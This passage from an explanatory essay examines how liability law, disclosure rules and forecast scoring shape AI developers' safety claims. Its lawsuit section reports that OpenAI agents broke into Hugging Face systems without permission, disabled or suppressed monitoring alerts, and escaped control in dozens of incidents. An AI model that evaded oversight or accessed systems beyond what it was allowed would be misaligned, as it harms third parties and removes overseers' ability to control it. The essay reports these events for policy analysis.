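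The inequality for when an optimistic claim is profitable includes liability as q_o·L_o − q_c·L_c, which is the developer's expected payment with the optimistic claim on record minus its expected payment with the candid one. The figures below are invented.

| What the claim changes | Expected payment, optimistic claim | Expected payment, candid claim | Effect of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court punishes the misleading claim | 0.5% × $12 billion = $60 million | 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million | Optimism costs $10 million |
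| The court punishes written knowledge of the risk | 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million | 0.5% × $15 billion = $75 million | Optimism saves $25 million |
| The candid warning prevents incidents | 0.5% × $12 billion = $60 million | 0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million | Optimism costs $50 million |
| Nothing, because either award exceeds the developer's $8 billion in assets | 0.5% × $8 billion = $40 million | 0.5% × $8 billion = $40 million | None |

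The same legal system could produce any of these results. A jury may award more against an optimistic developer if it feels deceived, or more against a candid one if it reads a memo predicting the accident. Liability has its largest effect here when the candid report changes what users do, because the developer then avoids most of the incidents instead of only reducing the damages it owes.

Candour can both raise the award and make an incident less likely. Suppose it raises the award from $10 billion to $15 billion. The developer then breaks even when q_c × $15 billion equals $50 million, so q_c is about 0.33 percent. The candid report would have to prevent one incident in three to offset the extra damages.

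That seems possible for some everyday harms. A business that learns an AI agent sometimes deletes files can restrict the agent's access. It is much less likely when the harm comes from a criminal who wants the model to be dangerous, or from a model that escapes during internal testing. For example, reading OpenAI's system card more closely would have done little to protect Hugging Face.

All these amounts are also small compared with the $200 million that releasing sooner was worth in the earlier example. Even where liability encourages candour, the developer may need another incentive.

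### When the developer can't pay

In the bottom row of the table, the court would award $12 billion against one developer and $10 billion against the other, but it can collect only $8 billion from either. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed defendants who can't pay the full damages they owe in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his analysis to small companies that sell automated legal advice to thousands of users. Frontier developers are far richer than these companies but could also do far more damage.

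*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) illustrates how much deterrence can disappear with the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costing $10 million cuts the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, an advanced one costing $50 million cuts it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million cuts it to 0.1 percent.

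The comprehensive programme is easily the best when all the harm is counted. It costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents $1.8 billion in expected damage. But under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $5 billion. Its total expected cost is $60 million with the basic programme ($10 million in spending plus $50 million in expected losses), $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one, so it chooses the basic one.

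Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better here, because a careful developer may escape liability. If a court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million and owes nothing, which is less than the $60 million. He thinks the rule would also encourage the comprehensive programme, but on his figures the incentive is far too small. Escaping liability is worth at most $50 million to a developer with the basic programme, and the upgrade costs $190 million. If a court demanded the comprehensive programme, developers would probably stay with the basic one.

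The same difference between the rules matters for safety claims. The bottom row of the table describes strict liability. Under negligence, the published claim can still matter because the record may affect whether the developer loses the case. Suppose the developer has $8 billion to lose, the chance of an incident is 0.5 percent, and a candid record raises the plaintiff's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. Candour then adds $10 million to the developer's expected costs. It would reduce those costs if the record instead persuaded the jury that the developer was careful.

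Insurance could add to the money available to pay a judgment, but insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. Those policies cover businesses in general, so the figure is weak evidence of how much cover frontier developers have.

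### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, generally defends negligence law, though he worries most about how it treats evidence. A company that tests for a danger and records the results can later cite them as proof of reasonable care. But plaintiffs can use the same records to show that the product can cause the harm and that the company knew. A company that cares only about money may decide it is better off not testing.

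Market pressure already creates some of this reluctance, since bad test results put off customers, and liability adds to it. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but they usually have a regulator that can demand tests or punish concealment. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers have had no comparable regime, so they have a stronger incentive not to look for risks. He also thinks that not looking does more harm in AI, because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies that create them.

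Ramakrishnan gives two reasons to doubt that replacing negligence with strict liability would be enough to solve the problem. A candid memo is less useful to a plaintiff who does not have to prove carelessness, but a memo showing that executives knew of the risk can still bring punitive damages and may lead a jury to award more for pain and suffering. The plaintiff also still has to prove that the model caused the harm. Under strict liability this becomes the main obstacle, so evidence about causation is even more dangerous to the developer.

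He illustrates this with a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which would let anyone run it. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access online, its logs may contain evidence that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, victims will often be unable to show which model the criminal used. The riskier release therefore makes the developer less likely to have to pay. A jury might punish that choice as careless under negligence, but not under strict liability, where carelessness is not at issue.

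Liability exposes information as well as suppressing it. To prove negligence, plaintiffs have to investigate a company's testing, internal arguments and safety decisions, and what they find becomes public if it appears in a complaint or at trial. Private suits have helped start car recalls. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the damage litigation does to a company's reputation deters the company more than the money it loses. Litigation of this kind raises d, the inequality's term for the chance that somebody exposes an optimistic claim. Strict liability weakens this effect, since a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove fault has less reason to look for it.

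So liability gives the developer a reason to produce less evidence before an incident, and gives plaintiffs a reason to extract whatever exists afterwards. Plaintiffs can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, to obtain a memo about a dangerous result, but this can't make up for a test that nobody ran.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and wants the law to require investigation before any harm occurs. He also suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harms or to employ independent evaluators. His argument is theoretical, and he offers no case of an AI developer cancelling a test for fear of a lawsuit. Such a decision would leave little trace, though, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

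### The case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued for much stricter rules. As Ramakrishnan presents it, Weil's case begins with a limit of negligence law, which holds a developer liable only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. Some dangerous model behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent yet, so there may be no such precaution. The developer would then owe nothing, even though it chose to release a system it did not understand. Strict liability would require it to pay for the resulting harm.

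Weil also points to the difficulty of proving causation. A plaintiff may show that a developer should have tested more and still lose, because she must also show that more testing would have prevented her injury. She may never be able to prove this if the model's workings are opaque even to its makers. Strict liability would require her to show only that the model caused the harm.

Strict liability is attractive for safety claims because a developer that has to pay whether or not it foresaw an accident would gain less by disputing what it knew. It loses one of its reasons to avoid putting warnings in writing, and it has a strong reason to learn about risks it can fix. For ordinary compensation, this is a serious answer to the worry that liability discourages candid records.

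Ramakrishnan disputes the legal premises. Courts can find a company negligent for releasing a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In other fields, courts have also made causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer negligence whenever a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. He found no AI developer that had defended such a case by claiming the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

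Strict liability alone does not deter harm beyond the value of a company's assets, so Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for punitive damages. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether one million or two million people died. Punitive damages can restore some of that deterrence if courts award them after smaller incidents, while the developer can still pay.

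Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets. Its model has a 1 percent chance of causing an incident that costs $100 million, and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $101 million, but the developer expects to pay only $6 million, because a court could collect just $50 billion after the catastrophe. A court could make the developer account for the other $95 million by adding $9.5 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller incident occurs, since 1 percent of $9.5 billion is $95 million. The developer would then have a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though it could never pay for all the damage.

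This would greatly improve deterrence, but American courts would find it difficult to do under current law. The award in the example is 95 times the victim's loss, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards far above nine times the loss would be constitutional. Punitive damages also normally depend on what the defendant knew or recklessly ignored, so a developer's candid records could again be used against it.

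If the law removed both obstacles and based the award on the risk itself, the court would need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and the developer's own risk forecast would be an obvious source. If the developer in the example had published 0.001 percent instead of 0.01 percent and the court believed it, the punitive award would fall to $950 million. The optimistic forecast would save the developer about $86 million in expected payments. The remedy would therefore encourage the developer to understate the risk as well as to build a safer model, unless the court had an estimate from independent evaluators or a way to penalize a forecast that was too low when the developer made it.

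### What lawyers did to breach investigations

Cybersecurity has a longer record of what companies write down when they expect lawsuits. In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how such laws let people learn that their data was stolen and sue over it. In a 2015 survey the paper cites, breached companies' legal costs averaged $1.07 million, more than they spent on detecting and investigating the breach.

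Lawyers then took charge of the investigations. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) gives confidentiality as an important reason. American law lets clients withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, and some material prepared for litigation, from the other side in a lawsuit. If a lawyer directs the technical experts who investigate a breach, the company has a better chance of keeping their findings out of court. It can improve that chance further by limiting what the experts write and who may read it.

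The research drew on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Some of the practices began before any breach. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the finding that lawyers "explicitly tried to prevent risk assessment reports" that showed glaring vulnerabilities, such as reports with red labels. This is the most worrying part of the research for AI, because such a report resembles an internal draft of a safety claim. An engineer who can't write "severe" in red will produce a more reassuring document, even if everyone involved knows about the flaw.

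Insurers did not correct the problem. They could have collected details of each incident to learn which defences work, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes did not want those details on record. Insurers also based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that documented and fixed its weaknesses might not pay any less. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, similarly warn that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They think the design of liability rules can reduce or worsen this.

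Interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are or how much they weakened security. AI developers also have more reason to publish than a breached retailer, which gains little from describing its own security. A frontier developer uses its model reports to attract customers and now has a legal duty to publish at least a summary, so its lawyers can soften a report but can't eliminate it. The pressure on internal drafts and unpublished assessments is probably more alike for AI developers and breached companies, since a plaintiff would ask for those documents.

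The cybersecurity researchers proposed stronger confidentiality protection for investigations, together with new duties to collect and share forensic evidence, so that lawyers could protect their advice without hiding the facts.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, gives some support to the opposite idea, that companies become more open once a harm affects them. It compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed about the relevant type of risk. When a company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident, it eventually did so in 9 percent of cases. The figure was 25 percent for fraud, which the study attributes to pressure that eventually reaches the company. Disclosure was rare for some other harms. Amazon, for example, had already disclosed the type of risk in only 8 of 150 incidents in which its AI systems injured workers or failed users.

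The comparison covers corporate disclosures in general and does not isolate the effect of liability. Five large companies account for 76 percent of the matched incidents, and a single error may be too small to matter to a company the size of Alphabet. This is consistent with how damages affect incentives, because a payment that is trivial relative to a company's revenue gives it little reason to disclose.

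### The rules in December 2026

American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, which matters because product liability gives plaintiffs claims for defective design and failure to warn. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it formed part of a physical object. But in 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about an app's design go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a boy who had used the company's chatbot and died by suicide. The ruling came before any trial and did not decide whether the app was defective.

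The European Union has gone further by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. If the person has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This makes it riskier to hide an existing test result, but has less effect when the company never ran the test.

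A separate European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring fault-based lawsuits over harm from AI. The European Commission withdrew it, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, offered US state legislatures two model bills in 2026. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for frontier developers when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims could recover damages without proving a defect. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm. It would therefore gain less from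 releasing the model in a form that is harder to trace, provided that victims could still identify the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would do more to shape the records developers keep. It would classify frontier models as products and direct courts to consider whether the developer's testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. The developer would have to keep its test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If it failed to produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against it.

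The bill is a sensible response to the fear that liability discourages testing, because a developer could no longer count on a lack of testing to protect it. But the court would still have to decide which tests were reasonable, and the developer knows much more about that than the judge. A damaging test result would also hurt the developer as much as it does now.

### Lawsuits after the Hugging Face intrusion

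The attack on Hugging Face has led to several lawsuits, but no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued on September 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke a California law against knowingly accessing computer systems without permission. LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January 1, that prevents the developer or user of an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

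That law removes one excuse, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. Internal warnings about earlier escapes would help prove this. A company that had investigated less might find it easier to deny knowledge, and Ramakrishnan worries about this incentive not to investigate.

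LASST faces another difficulty because the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. According to The Pulse of NH, the group claims the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

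Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, cited the attack in asking for a temporary injunction. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Florida also wants the court to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety or failing to warn that the product is unsafe. Such an order would directly affect OpenAI's safety claims, even without another incident.

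California's November 16 suit against OpenAI shows how a developer's candour can hurt it. The Associated Press reports that the state cited OpenAI's own publications to argue that its safety assurances were deceptive. OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers could conclude that they should publish less about such problems, though California objects to OpenAI giving reassurances that it says didn't match the findings, not to OpenAI publishing the findings.

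The state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators about more than 80. If that is correct, investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not voluntarily made public. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and OpenAI may have had reasons for leaving some out.

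Damages from the attack itself may be modest. Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five datasets belonging to customers, all apparently related to the tests the agents were trying to pass. Hugging Face is not one of these three plaintiffs, who mainly want court orders, penalties or the surrender of profits rather than compensation for the company's losses. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California wants OpenAI to give up any profits the court traces to misconduct. A developer that considered only the likely compensation would learn little from the attack about the cost of an optimistic claim.

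Other suits involve much more serious injuries. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions British Columbia's suit over a mass school shooting. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years, and sometimes decades, can pass between the filing of such a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first. OpenAI, meanwhile, released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after publishing the system card for GPT-5.6. Its staff will write many more safety claims before any court decides whether the company should have published all 80 incidents, or would have been safer in court had it published none.

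## How far a risk forecast can be checked

A company's forecast of next quarter's earnings can be checked against its accounts within months. A developer that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent may never learn whether the figure was right. A disclosure duty could require such forecasts, but it would make them more accurate only if somebody could later show that a figure was too low, which is close to impossible for catastrophes. Forecasts of test results, new capabilities and smaller failures are much easier to check.

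### Grading a probability

A single event can't prove a forecast of 1 percent right or wrong. If the harm happens, the forecaster may have been unlucky, and if it doesn't, a forecast of 5 percent would have looked just as reasonable. A regulator can still grade forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster can't raise its expected score by misstating the probability it believes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, note that paying an expert $5 whatever she forecasts meets this definition but gives her no reason to be accurate. They look for *strictly* proper rules, under which any forecast that differs from her belief lowers her expected score.

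The Brier and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper. Let p be the stated probability of harm, and let x be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower loss is better.

Brier loss = (p − x)²

Logarithmic loss = −ln(p) if the harm happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

If the true probability is q, a developer that states p expects a Brier loss of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

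The term q(1 − q) comes from chance, and the developer cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating the risk, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Suppose the true yearly risk is 1 percent and the developer states 0.1 percent. Under the Brier score, the misstatement adds (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081 to the developer's expected loss. An honest developer's expected loss is already 0.0099, so understating the risk tenfold makes the expected score less than 1 percent worse. The logarithmic rule penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily. The same misstatement raises the expected loss from about 0.056 to 0.070, or by a quarter.

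A regulator could turn these scores into fines. To cancel the $200 million gain from an optimistic claim in the earlier example, it would have to charge about $2.5 trillion per point of Brier loss, or $14 billion per point of logarithmic loss. With the logarithmic fines, a developer that had stated a risk of 0.1 percent would owe about $98 billion after an incident, and one that had stated 1 percent would owe about $65 billion. If each had $50 billion in reachable assets, both would lose all of it, so the more honest claim would not reduce the developer's loss. Only the difference between the fines affects the incentive, so the regulator could lower both by the same amount, but the victims of the incident would be claiming the same assets.

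In a year without an incident, the optimistic developer gets the better score under either rule. Each rule penalizes its optimism only after harm has occurred. If that harm is a catastrophe, the developer may be unable to pay a fine based on its forecast, which is also the main weakness of incident liability.

### What a clean record proves

Most years will probably pass without a catastrophe, so readers will have little evidence besides a clean record. If each model-year (one model in service for one year) carries the same independent risk q of an incident, the chance of n model-years without an incident is (1 − q)ⁿ.

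| Model-years observed | Chance of no incident if the yearly risk is 1% | Chance of no incident if the yearly risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

Ten model-years without an incident barely help distinguish an annual risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely would afterwards put the chance of the lower one at 52 percent. It takes about 300 incident-free model-years to support, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the risk is at most 1 percent, because a higher risk would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. Supporting the claim that it is at most 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

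If the industry kept fifty frontier models in service, it would accumulate 300 model-years of experience in six years and 3,000 in sixty. But developers can replace a model within months, and experience with an old model is only limited evidence about a stronger one. Models in service at the same time may also share methods and safeguards, so a hidden flaw in one may be present in many others. Fifty model-years can therefore provide much less information than they would if the models were independent.

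Readers would learn more from an incident. The chance of at least one incident in ten model-years is 10 percent at the higher risk and 1 percent at the lower. After an incident, the same reader would put the chance that the higher figure is correct at 91 percent, although the developer could still attribute it to bad luck.

If a company understates the risk of a catastrophe, the chance of exposure (d in the earlier inequality) stays close to zero until the catastrophe happens, unless an employee or an internal document reveals that the company's own estimate was higher. When exposure is this unlikely, even a very large penalty for false statements has little effect.

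### Passing a test without knowing anything

A regulator could instead examine a long series of forecasts and check whether they are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that events given a 20 percent chance happened about 20 percent of the time. Calibration alone does not show that a developer understands the risks, because Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever happens.

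Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who decides each day whether it rains and may be trying to make the forecasts fail. If the forecaster knows the rainmaker's plan, which may involve chance, she can work out the probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest ten percentage points and announce it. She will then be calibrated, apart from a small error. On the days when she says 70 percent, for example, the real probability is between 65 and 75 percent, so over many such days it rains about 70 percent of the time.

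A real forecaster doesn't know the plan. But if the game lasts a fixed number of days and allows a limited list of forecasts, it is finite, so von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. It implies that if she has a good reply to each possible plan, she also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. This is guaranteed only because she can choose her forecasts partly at random. She can follow the strategy without learning anything about the weather. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of ten percentage points and a million days for an error of one.

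Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, explain why a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass is a problem for anyone who hires experts. Suppose a regulator pays for a forecast but charges a larger penalty if the forecaster fails the test, hoping that only a forecaster who knows the probabilities will accept. An ignorant forecaster who can make herself almost certain to pass will accept too. The problem extends beyond calibration to every test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed, provided that someone who knows the true probabilities would probably pass.

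To make a test harder to manipulate, the regulator can demand the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including what she would predict after events that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni construct such a test that no random strategy can be sure of passing. The regulator can also restrict the theories it accepts. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) does this for theories in which the order of the outcomes carries no information. Manipulating a test can also require more computation than the forecaster can manage. Choosing the test at random helps less than one might expect, because a forecaster who knows the odds of each test can prepare for them.

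Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster would probably fail their test, and they don't confidently recommend using it. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcome, although earlier work found that simple contracts of this kind have a similar weakness.

Frontier developers make far too few forecasts of serious harm to use a strategy that needs a thousand rounds, but they know a good deal about their models and could more easily exploit a different flaw. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert who knows the probabilities can pass a calibration test while giving less precise forecasts than it could. Suppose half of a company's models carry a 1 percent risk and half carry 9 percent, and a regulator restricts any model with a forecast above 6 percent. If the company forecasts 5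 percent for every model, its forecasts are calibrated, because about 5 percent of the models do cause incidents. But it has also released the riskier models without restriction by forecasting little more than half their true risk.

A Brier score would penalize this, since a gap of four percentage points adds 0.0016 to the expected loss on each model. But the regulator doesn't know what score a candid company would have achieved, so it would do better to have outsiders forecast the same models and compare their scores with the company's than to set a pass mark.

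### When a high forecast stops the release

A forecast of high risk may persuade a developer or regulator to hold a model back, and then nobody learns how much harm it would have done. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives experts a reason to lie. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the better forecast, and pays an expert for improving the forecasts. The current forecasts give solar a two in three chance of making a profit and wind a two in five chance.

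The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one in three. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she can expect to earn two-ninths of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

The missing outcomes also distort the record of an honest developer. Suppose a company builds 1,000 models that each carry a 3 percent risk. It estimates the risk at 1 percent for half of them and 5 percent for the rest, and releases only the models it rated at 1 percent. It expects 5 incidents among the 500 released models and gets about 15. The company seems to have understated risk by a factor of three, although its estimates were right on average, because it never released the models whose risk it overestimated. A regulator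 couldn't distinguish this record from that of a company that understated every risk. An evaluator who exaggerates every risk, on the other hand, may never be corrected if people always take her advice.

Chen and colleagues prove that if a decision-maker wants forecasters to maximize their expected scores only by reporting what they believe, it must give every option some chance of being chosen and divide each score by the probability of the option it chose. For instance, a regulator might release a random 1 in 20 of the models it would otherwise hold back, and multiply the scores from those releases by 20. On average, each forecast would then count as much as if every model had been released.

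The drawback is that the regulator sometimes releases a model that everyone believes to be dangerous. If such a model has a 5 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the lottery costs $25 million in expected harm for each model that enters it. A lottery of 1 in 1,000 would cost only $500,000, but the regulator would have to multiply the scores by 1,000, which would again produce fines that no company could pay. A government is very unlikely to release a suspected weapons assistant by lottery, and it shouldn't. It could randomize smaller choices, such as which models get a supervised trial with a few hundred trusted users, though such a trial would reveal little about what criminals might do.

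Scoring two forecasters against each other might avoid the lottery. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that if at least two forecasters compete for a fixed total score, the decision-maker can choose correctly by taking the option with the best forecast. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision toward an option that is easy to forecast, because it is just as easy for the rival. An outside evaluator could serve as the developer's rival. However, the result assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, and a developer with $200 million at stake in a release also cares about the money.

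Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) has the decision-maker compensate experts who have a stake in the decision for any loss they suffer from a decision based on their honest forecast. For AI, this would mean paying a developer about $200 million for admitting that its model is too dangerous to release, which would also make dangerous models profitable to build. Chen and colleagues add that Boutilier's model covers only events that the decision doesn't affect, whereas the harm from an AI model depends heavily on whether anyone releases it.

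Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker that needs only a recommendation can get an honest one without a lottery by aligning the expert's pay with its own interests. Incident liability does roughly this when the developer can pay for all the harm. The developer then has a reason to release only models whose benefits exceed their risks, but the public still doesn't learn how large the developer thinks the risk is.

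### Forecasts that people can check within months

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) takes a more practical approach, in which experts forecast a substitute that people can observe whatever the decision, so the score doesn't depend on it. Test results are natural substitutes in AI because a developer can test a model it never releases.

Before the final tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have stated the probability that Sol would finish the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in at least half of its ten attempts. Sol finished it in seven of the ten. A forecast of 10 percent would have had a Brier loss of 0.81, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 60 percent (lower is better). A model report contains dozens of results, so a company could build a substantial record of forecasts in a year. The record would show how well the company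 understands its models before it tests them, which is useful to know when its safety claims go well beyond its tests.

A developer that both makes the forecast and runs the test can cheat by trying the test before making the forecast or by adjusting how hard it tries. Outsiders with no reason to please the developer should therefore choose and run some of the tests. Kodama and Chen note that the EU Code also requires signatories to give their risk-management staff incentives to estimate risk correctly. One way to do this would be a bonus based on a proper scoring rule, which would reward the people who write the estimates for accuracy even if their employer prefers more reassuring numbers.

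Forecasts of everyday behaviour are easy to check after release. OpenAI predicted about 86 harassment violations by Sol per million conversation turns. If that forecast were right, chance would be very unlikely to produce 172. Only OpenAI has the conversations, though, so an outsider would need access to a sample and to the grading method.

The Code's forecasts of when a company will reach its next risk tier are the closest thing in current rules to a forecast that regulators could score. Suppose a company gives a 10 percent chance of reaching its next cyber tier by June 2027 and reaches it in May. Its Brier loss is 0.81, whereas a 40 percent forecast would have given a loss of 0.36. The Code covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The AI Office could therefore compare several dates from each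 signatory, but unexpectedly fast or slow AI progress would make many of them wrong at once.

This check is weak because the company defines the tiers and largely decides when it has reached one. If it forecast that it would reach a tier in December, it can put off the decisive test until then. The forecast's score would mean little unless an outside evaluator ran the test at fixed intervals.

Near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test environment without hurting anyone, are more common than catastrophes, so they produce evidence faster. If a developer forecasts two escapes a year, ten in one year would be enough to discredit the forecast, because the chance of ten or more at the forecast rate is about 1 in 20,000.

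The law already requires some of this information. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state if a model deceptively subverts its controls, although behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception doesn't count. The EU Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, and requires a root cause analysis. Singer and colleagues think California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

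The dispute over OpenAI's incidents shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on which count it is checked against. If California's account is right, a forecast of 30 would look excellent against the 27 cases that OpenAI had made public but far too low against the more than 80 that it reported to investigators. Scoring forecasts would give developers another reason not to look for near misses. Nobody knows how often a near miss turns into a disaster. Eighty near misses imply 0.8 expected disasters if the rate is one in 100, but 0.008 if it is one in 10,000.

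Outsiders can also repeat a developer's tests, though they can't easily confirm that a model is unable to do something. If a model succeeds at an attack in 1 percent of attempts, an outsider who tries 100 times has a 37 percent chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed. After 100 failures, the outsider can say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 3 percent, and only for the methods tried. A single success would still refute a developer's claim that the model can't carry out the attack, without anyone having to be harmed first.

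### From capability to harm

A company with an excellent record of forecasting capabilities may still forecast harm poorly. Capability depends on the model, whereas harm also depends on who tries to misuse it, whether the safeguards hold, and how well the victims can defend themselves. Suppose two companies both give a 90 percent chance that a model will be able to carry out a serious attack. One thinks there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will try, a 10 percent chance that the safeguards will then fail, and a 20 percent chance that the attack will cause a disaster, so it forecasts a 0.9 percent chance of disaster. The other puts those chances at 10, 1 and 10 percent, so its forecast is 0.009 percent. Their forecasts of disaster differ by a factor of 100, but their capability forecasts would get the same score.

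Companies may also have different motives when forecasting harm than when forecasting benchmark scores. A developer gains little from misjudging a benchmark, and it may even want to forecast impressive abilities for its investors. It gains much more from a low forecast of harm. It could build a reputation on many small honest forecasts, then use that reputation to make a dishonest one credible when a release depends on it.

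The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* is one of the few attempts to score the accuracy of people who also forecast catastrophic risks. In 2022 the Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. On the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

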